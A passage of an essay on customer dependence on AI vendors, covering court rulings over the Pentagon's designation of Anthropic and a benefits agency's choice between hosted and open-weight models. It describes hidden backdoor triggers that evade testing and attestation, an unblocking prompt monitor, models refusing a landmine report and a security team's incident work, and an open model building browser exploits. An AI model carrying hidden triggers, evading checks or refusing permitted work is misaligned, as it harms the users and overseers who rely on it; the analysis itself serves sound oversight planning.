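Many customers of hosted models could reasonably have similar fears, since their vendor can change a filter or cut off access at any time. But Claude Gov does not run under Anthropic's control. Anthropic told the courts that it has no back door or remote off switch in the classified systems where Claude runs. In evidence that the government did not rebut, it said that it cannot access, alter or shut down the model after handing it to the Department or a contractor. The model does not change by itself. Anthropic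 also cannot update it like ordinary software, because a new version is a separately trained model that completely replaces the old one.

Anthropic also cannot read the Department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. The benefits agency's vendor, by contrast, usually keeps a copy of every request and can block any of them.

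The Department and outside cloud companies test each new Claude model before the Department approves it. Evaluators send the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Department's feedback.

The government changed its argument as this evidence came in. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off the Department's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the danger in new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were saying that the Department's true concern was not real-time access but the risk that Anthropic might secretly build its own moral and policy judgments into a future model before delivering it.

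This later argument is stronger on technical grounds, because a company that trains a model decides much of how it will behave, and nobody can identify those decisions by inspecting the weights. But the argument applies to every vendor. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so if the Department replaced Claude, it would have the same technical problem and would have to trust a different company.

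### Two courts and two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a law about sensitive defence systems. The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering covert acts, not a supplier's open insistence on its contract terms. She found no sign that Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, and ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for publicly criticising it. The Department could still buy from someone else.

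Lin noticed a gap in the government's reasoning about hidden behaviour. The official record did not discuss the Department's ability to test each model before using it, or explain why such tests would miss drift or hidden biases. She also noted that many other suppliers of defence technology could try to hide an unwanted function in an update.

Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one (No. 26-1049). That designation relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose broader definition covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that manipulation does not require a bad motive. The definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it",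 according to Bot Mutiny's account of the opinion.

The D.C. Circuit majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical commentary by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains that this definition could cover training a model to decline certain tasks, even if the vendor tells the customer exactly what it has done.

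The majority answered Anthropic's point about the off switch by pointing to future versions of Claude. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes each version's behaviour through training, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Katsas wrote that the Department reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

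The same two judges had worried about unpredictability at the hearing in May. Katsas said that the model might not work as the government wanted, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Unpredictability is a reason for caution, but it is a different danger from deliberate manipulation, because a vendor may not know that its model will fail in a particular situation.

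The majority also accepted that Hegseth could break with Anthropic entirely rather than investigate every use that each of the Department's main contractors might make of Claude. That investigation would have taken time and money and left some uncertainty. The benefits agency has only one use and one table of duties, so a similar inquiry would be fairly easy.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law's other examples, such as sabotage, showed that Congress meant subversive acts carried out by deception, whereas Anthropic had been honest about the limits it wanted to enforce. Under the majority's reading, she warned, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Her distinction between deception and honesty matters to customers generally, because they can't negotiate over a restriction that a vendor hides in a model, or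 switch vendors to avoid it.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But Lin found that the Department had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought the Department had acted because the company refused a contract term.

Both cases may continue. The government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, which was still open in mid-November according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's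 own words suggest that it had other threats in mind. On 20 November Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

### Changing a model later and shaping it beforehand

A vendor that hosts a model keeps its power over the customer for as long as the customer uses the model. If the vendor instead delivers a finished model to the customer's own systems, it exercises most of its power during training. The customer therefore needs different protection in each case.

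| | Hosted model | Delivered model, as at the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor can do after the customer's tests | Change the weights, added text or filters, or cut off access | Decline to supply the next version |
| What the tests describe | The model on the day of the test | The model the customer will go on using |
| What happens when someone finds a fault | The vendor can correct it for every customer at once, or make it worse | The fault stays until the customer works around it or installs a new version |
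| What protects the customer most | Notice, repeated tests and a tested substitute | Long tests before approval, a deep audit, and a hash to confirm that the installed file is the tested one |

A model whose weights never change can still surprise its users, because it may meet a situation that nobody tested. Suppose a vendor trains a model to avoid helping with weapons, and months later it refuses to summarise a report on clearing landmines. The vendor has not changed the model in the meantime, and it would have refused the same request from the start. This is the innocent version of what worried Katsas. Realistic tests on many kinds of work should find most such cases.

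A fault that someone has deliberately hidden is much harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one particular code name, test prompts without that name will produce clean results, however many there are. An auditor with the weights has more ways to search for a hidden trigger, but Taylor and colleagues had the weights and still misjudged three models out of five. Attestation would not help either, because the trigger would already be in the attested file and the hash would match. The Department's tests therefore gave it good evidence about ordinary behaviour and weak evidence about sabotage, whichever company supplied the model.

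The benefits agency has much less reason than the Pentagon to fear sabotage. It could also keep using the same version of a model for longer, because it can include any new law with each request. The military wants the newest abilities and has to accept new versions to get them.

When the agency does change models, it can start by using the new version for 1 per cent of its letters, or about 27 a day. If the new version had a fault in one letter in 100, about two claimants would get a faulty letter in the first week, compared with about 190 if the agency had switched everything at once. The agency can switch gradually only while the old version is still running. It would decide how long to keep a delivered model running, but the vendor decides for a hosted model unless the contract says otherwise, and a government order can overrule them both.

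## Choosing what to do when a vendor will not provide a needed power

Suppose the benefits agency's vendor will not correct a recurring fault in the reasons some letters give, and will not sign a record of which model wrote each letter. The agency has six ways to respond, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive, although the order depends on how many letters each one affects.

| Response | What it can replace | What stays missing | Main cost | How the agency would notice it failing |
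|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add controls around the hosted model | Editing, for anything that software or staff can check | Audits of the model's internals; attestation | Staff time | Readers miss faulty drafts that a supervisor has planted |
| Narrow the use | Any power that only the dropped letters needed | The same powers for the remaining letters | Staff write the dropped letters | Logs show staff sending excluded cases to the model |
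| Let a third party hold the power | Auditing, and part of attestation | Editing | A share of the fee, if other customers join | The latest report covers an older version |
| Keep a second model ready | The vendor's promise to keep supplying the first | Whatever the second vendor also refuses | Repeating every test | The standby fails its monthly test |
| Move to an open-weight model | Editing, white-box audits, proof of version | An explanation of each decision; the developer's data | Specialists and machines | Security updates wait for weeks, or a specialist leaves and nobody can do the job |
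| Do without AI | All three powers | Nothing, but staff also make mistakes | Far more staff time | Backlogs and complaints grow |

### Working around the hosted model

The agency already has software to insert the appeal deadline, and can do the same for everything else that can be taken from the case file, such as dates and sums. To check the reasons, staff would have to read the types of letter that most often contain errors.

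People who have just read a hundred correct letters may stop looking closely at the next one. A supervisor can measure this by planting 50 drafts with known faults each month and removing them before any are posted. If readers catch 40, they are probably catching about 67 to 89 per cent of real faults.

Narrowing the use works best when the faults are concentrated in a few types of letter, which the agency can exclude. A caseworker with a backlog will be tempted to send an excluded case to the model anyway, so the agency's software should block those cases. The agency could also keep every type of letter but narrow what the model does, so that caseworkers enter the reasons themselves and the model only puts them into plain language.

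A third party, such as an auditor with deep access to the vendor's model, could hold a power for many customers at once. A third party could also help with disputed letters at almost no cost if the agency sent a hash of the day's log each evening to an outside body such as the national archive. This would satisfy a lawyer who suspects the agency of rewriting its records, but not one who suspects the vendor of returning the wrong model name.

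### Keeping a second model ready

Many large companies already use several models. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* cites a 2025 survey of 100 chief information officers in which 37 per cent used five or more. Some companies use software to choose a model for each request by price or availability, or send the same request to several models and have another model pick the best answer.

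Both arrangements make a company less dependent on one vendor, but OpenMined warns that the software may send confidential material to the wrong company, and that the judging model may reject the only correct answer. Models from different developers also share some weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. It can be hard to tell which company is responsible for a bad result. The agency would do better to keep its second model as a standby, so that each letter still comes from one known model.

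Suppose the standby costs $30,000 a year to prepare and test. Without it, staff would write letters from templates during an interruption. Each letter would take six minutes, which costs $4 at $40 an hour. An interruption of 19 days, as long as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026, would affect about 52,000 letters and cost $208,000. The standby would therefore save money on average if the yearly chance of such an interruption is above about one in seven. It is probably worth having even if the chance is lower, because without it the agency would also have to find roughly 50 extra people at short notice. The agency could send 1 per cent of its letters through the standby all year, so that staff notice if it stops working.

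### What open weights give the agency

If the agency ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could fine-tune the model on corrected letters, try the more direct editing methods and test the result without asking anyone. It could let an independent examiner inspect the model's internal activity or retrain a copy. It could also record the hash of the weights with every letter. No vendor could withdraw the version the agency had tested.

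Even with the weights, the agency could not tell why the model gave a claimant one reason rather than another, and neither can the developer. The reasons would still have to come from the case file. An auditor may also be unable to trace a fault to the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for certain information about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined came with that information. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it had no reason to exaggerate this weakness.

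The agency would also take on work the vendor used to do. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named computing costs as a challenge with open models, 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance, and 24 per cent named maintenance. Only 17 per cent said the models did not perform well enough. Developers also got open models into real use less often than closed ones, by 12 percentage points.

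The agency would have to secure the machines that hold the case files and promptly update the software that runs the model. It would also need its own filter for hidden instructions in documents from claimants, and its own rules to prevent misuse by staff, since the model may refuse very little.

### The performance gap

The best open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, and researchers usually express the gap in months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap as of 3 December, when the leading open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337 on an index that combines many tests. The first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases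 a better open-weight model.

Other measures give larger gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's studies, put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January on its general index. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two recent open-weight models with closed ones and found a cybersecurity lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

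The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Some models may have seen the public questions in training, which is another reason for the agency to test models on its own closed case files.

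The agency may also be unable to run the leading open-weight model. According to Mozilla, in September 2026 the best model that fitted on a single server scored ten points below the top of one widely used index, and the best that fitted on a single graphics processor scored 23 points below. On a test of professional work graded by experts, Claude Fable 5 led Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which normally means that graders prefer the leader's work about 63 per cent of the time.

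A lag of several months may make no difference to a letter about housing costs, even if it seems serious to a company competing to build the best software. If an older hosted model already passed the agency's acceptance test, an open-weight model of similar ability may well pass too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automated work, and writing a million similar letters is work of that kind. The agency should therefore run the test rather than choose a model by its rank.

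### Where the leading open models come from

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Mozilla found that eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China. The best American open-weight model on Raschka's measure, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, so an agency that ruled out Chinese models would currently accept about three more months of lag.

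An agency can run a Chinese model on its own machines without sending any claimant's data to China, but it still has to consider whether the developer left a hidden trigger in the model. That risk exists with a model from any country, though a government may trust some developers less than others.

Political restrictions may therefore decide the choice before performance does. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in October that the United States had no blanket ban on the models but was restricting them, partly through bans on government purchases. An American benefits agency would have to check whether such a ban covered it. The Trump administration has also considered making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models publicly, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), though it was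 unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

The Chinese government could also limit supply. On 16 October it proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to its list of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, relays an account of the draft from a social media channel linked to Chinese state television. The draft would cover large models that have more than 2 trillion weights, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or rank among the top ten in the world in ability. The ability threshold could cover the Chinese models that customers most want.

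The proposal leaves room for open models for now. The commerce ministry's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026), exempts technology that developers have already released openly. A ministry spokesperson said in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that new open releases would get automatic licences almost immediately. According to the channel that Stan quotes, DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered and received permission to release their models openly and license them abroad. But the government could later stop issuing automatic licences. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argued in August that China had not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

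Such limits would affect the agency much more slowly than the loss of a hosted model, which a government can cause overnight by stopping the vendor's service. A government cannot delete a file from the agency's machines, so the agency could keep using its copy for years. It would not get the improvements in later versions, and might one day have to move to another developer's model.

### The argument over wide release

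Open weights give the same powers to people who want to do harm. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face used to investigate the attack on its systems. The model refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology that could be used for both medicine and weapons. Its developer, Z.ai, cannot enforce safeguards on copies that people have downloaded.

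There is now practical evidence of this danger. When Firefox's developers fix a security flaw in the browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the next model in the series, GLM-5.3, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each.

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, gave an influential reply before models could do this. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that restricting powerful models would give a few companies full access and leave everyone else with only what those companies allowed. He argues that determined people would still steal the weights, bribe someone for them or train their own models, and that wide release would let many more people find threats and defend against them. He wants governments to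 regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models.

Hugging Face's experience supports his point about defenders, since an open-weight model helped its staff when hosted ones refused. Regulating uses also suits the benefits agency, which is easy to identify and which claimants can take to court. The case for it is much weaker with anonymous attackers, because the police may never find them. Stealing a closely guarded model is also far harder than downloading a public one, so restrictions can still limit how many people have it.

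Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues instead that open-weight models have come so close to the best closed ones that limits on the closed ones no longer achieve much. The remaining lag gives defenders some months to prepare, so I would not call the limits useless, but they give defenders less time than they used to.

These arguments are mostly about whether a developer should release a model. An agency that downloads a model already on thousands of other machines adds very little to the danger. It would add more if it used its buying power to press a vendor to publish the weights of a model with dangerous abilities.

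### Arrangements between hosted and open

Some vendors let customers choose where a model runs but do not give them its weights to alter. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Expanding Claude availability and deployment choice on Google Cloud*, announced that customers could have Anthropic manage their Claude service on Google Cloud instead of using an "in-boundary" version that Google manages. The choice affects whose staff and software handle the case files, and whose mistakes can spoil the letters. In both versions, a company other than the customer runs the model.

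A more ambitious arrangement puts the model in the customer's own buildings. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on 2 December that Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic were going to do this with leading models. Such an arrangement can greatly reduce the vendor's control. After Anthropic delivered the Pentagon's version of Claude, for example, it could not read the department's prompts or alter the model. But a vendor can also install a machine on site and still control it remotely.

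Before paying for such a machine, the agency should ask who holds the key that unlocks the weights, whether the agency can refuse an update, and whether the model would keep working if the vendor cut the connection. It should also ask whether its auditor may run white-box tests on the machine. With good answers, the agency would get a stable version, private case files and perhaps a hash that a court could check. It would probably still depend on the vendor for any change to the weights. The agency could test whether the machine works without the connection by disconnecting it for a day each year.

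The vendor could also keep the model but make exceptions to its safeguards for customers who can prove who they are. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, promotes its own method of this kind, called Attribution-Based Control. With this method, Hugging Face would have sent the hosted model its log of the attack with evidence that the log came from its own systems and that the request came from an authorised security team responding to an incident. The vendor could have checked this evidence and lifted its filter for that request alone.

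This addresses Hugging Face's problem. Anthropic had already done something similar on a larger scale by vetting the organisations that got Claude Mythos 5. But evidence about where a log came from does not show what the person asking will do with the answer, and a thief with an employee's credentials could pass the same checks. The vendor would still decide whether to make the exception. OpenMined is still testing its method, so Hugging Face's advice to have a capable model ready on one's own machines remains the safer plan.

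The benefits agency could use such an exception if filters kept blocking its letters, but the exception would not help with the faulty reasons or the missing signatures. The agency would know that the exception had lapsed when refusals reappeared in its logs.

### The agency's decision

The figures in this example are invented, and an agency could substitute its own. The hosted model writes a million letters a year, and 5,000 of them give a wrong or misleading reason. Of these, 3,000 are among the 100,000 most complicated letters. Staff cost $40 an hour. They can check one of the model's letters in two minutes, catching 80 per cent of faults, or write a letter from a template in six minutes, making a mistake in one letter in 200. Each faulty letter that reaches a claimant costs $150, including the harm to her and the work of putting it right.

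The hosted model costs $20,000 a year. An open-weight model would need $120,000 for machines and $450,000 for three specialists, who would tune it until it made half as many errors as the hosted one. With either model, the agency would spend another $100,000 on tests and logs.

| Choice | Yearly spending | Faulty letters posted | Cost of the faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, no extra reading | $120,000 | 5,000 | $750,000 | $870,000 |
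| Hosted model, staff read the complicated letters | $253,000 | 2,600 | $390,000 | $643,000 |
| Hosted model, staff write the complicated letters | $518,000 | 2,500 | $375,000 | $893,000 |
| Open-weight model, staff read the complicated letters | $803,000 | 1,300 | $195,000 | $998,000 |
| No AI | $4,000,000 | 5,000 | $750,000 | $4,750,000 |

The agency should therefore keep the hosted model and have staff read the complicated letters. A standby model and a share of an independent audit would add about $32,000 to the cost of any hosted option, which is too little to change their ranking.

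The open-weight model becomes the best choice if a faulty letter costs more than about $420, because it sends out 1,300 fewer faulty letters for an extra $550,000. Errors would probably cost more than that at an agency whose model decided claims, since a family could lose its home over one wrong refusal.

The choice also depends on the number of letters, because the three specialists cost the same however many the model writes. If the other costs grew in proportion to volume, the open-weight model would become cheaper than the hosted one at about 4.7 million letters a year, which five agencies of this size could reach by sharing the specialists. But if tuning did not reduce the faults at all, the open-weight model would cost more at any volume, no matter how much harm each fault did.

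If staff caught fewer than about 30 per cent of the faults, the extra reading would cost more than it saved, and the agency would do better without it. The agency would learn the catch rate from the planted drafts within a few months.

Writing all the letters without AI would cost far too much, but it can make sense for rare types. Reading 3,000 test letters costs $4,000 in staff time, which would also pay for staff to write 1,000 letters from templates. Testing the model on a type of letter is hardly worth the money if the agency sends only 300 of them a year.

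A legal duty can override this calculation. If a court required proof of which version wrote each letter, and the vendor still refused to sign its records, the agency would have to give up the hosted model, whatever its price. The open-weight model would then be the cheapest remaining choice, provided that someone independent could confirm the agency's records.

By the same figures, halving the model's faults would save the agency $195,000 a year, almost ten times what it pays for the service. Before hiring three specialists, the agency should offer the vendor some of that money to correct the model.
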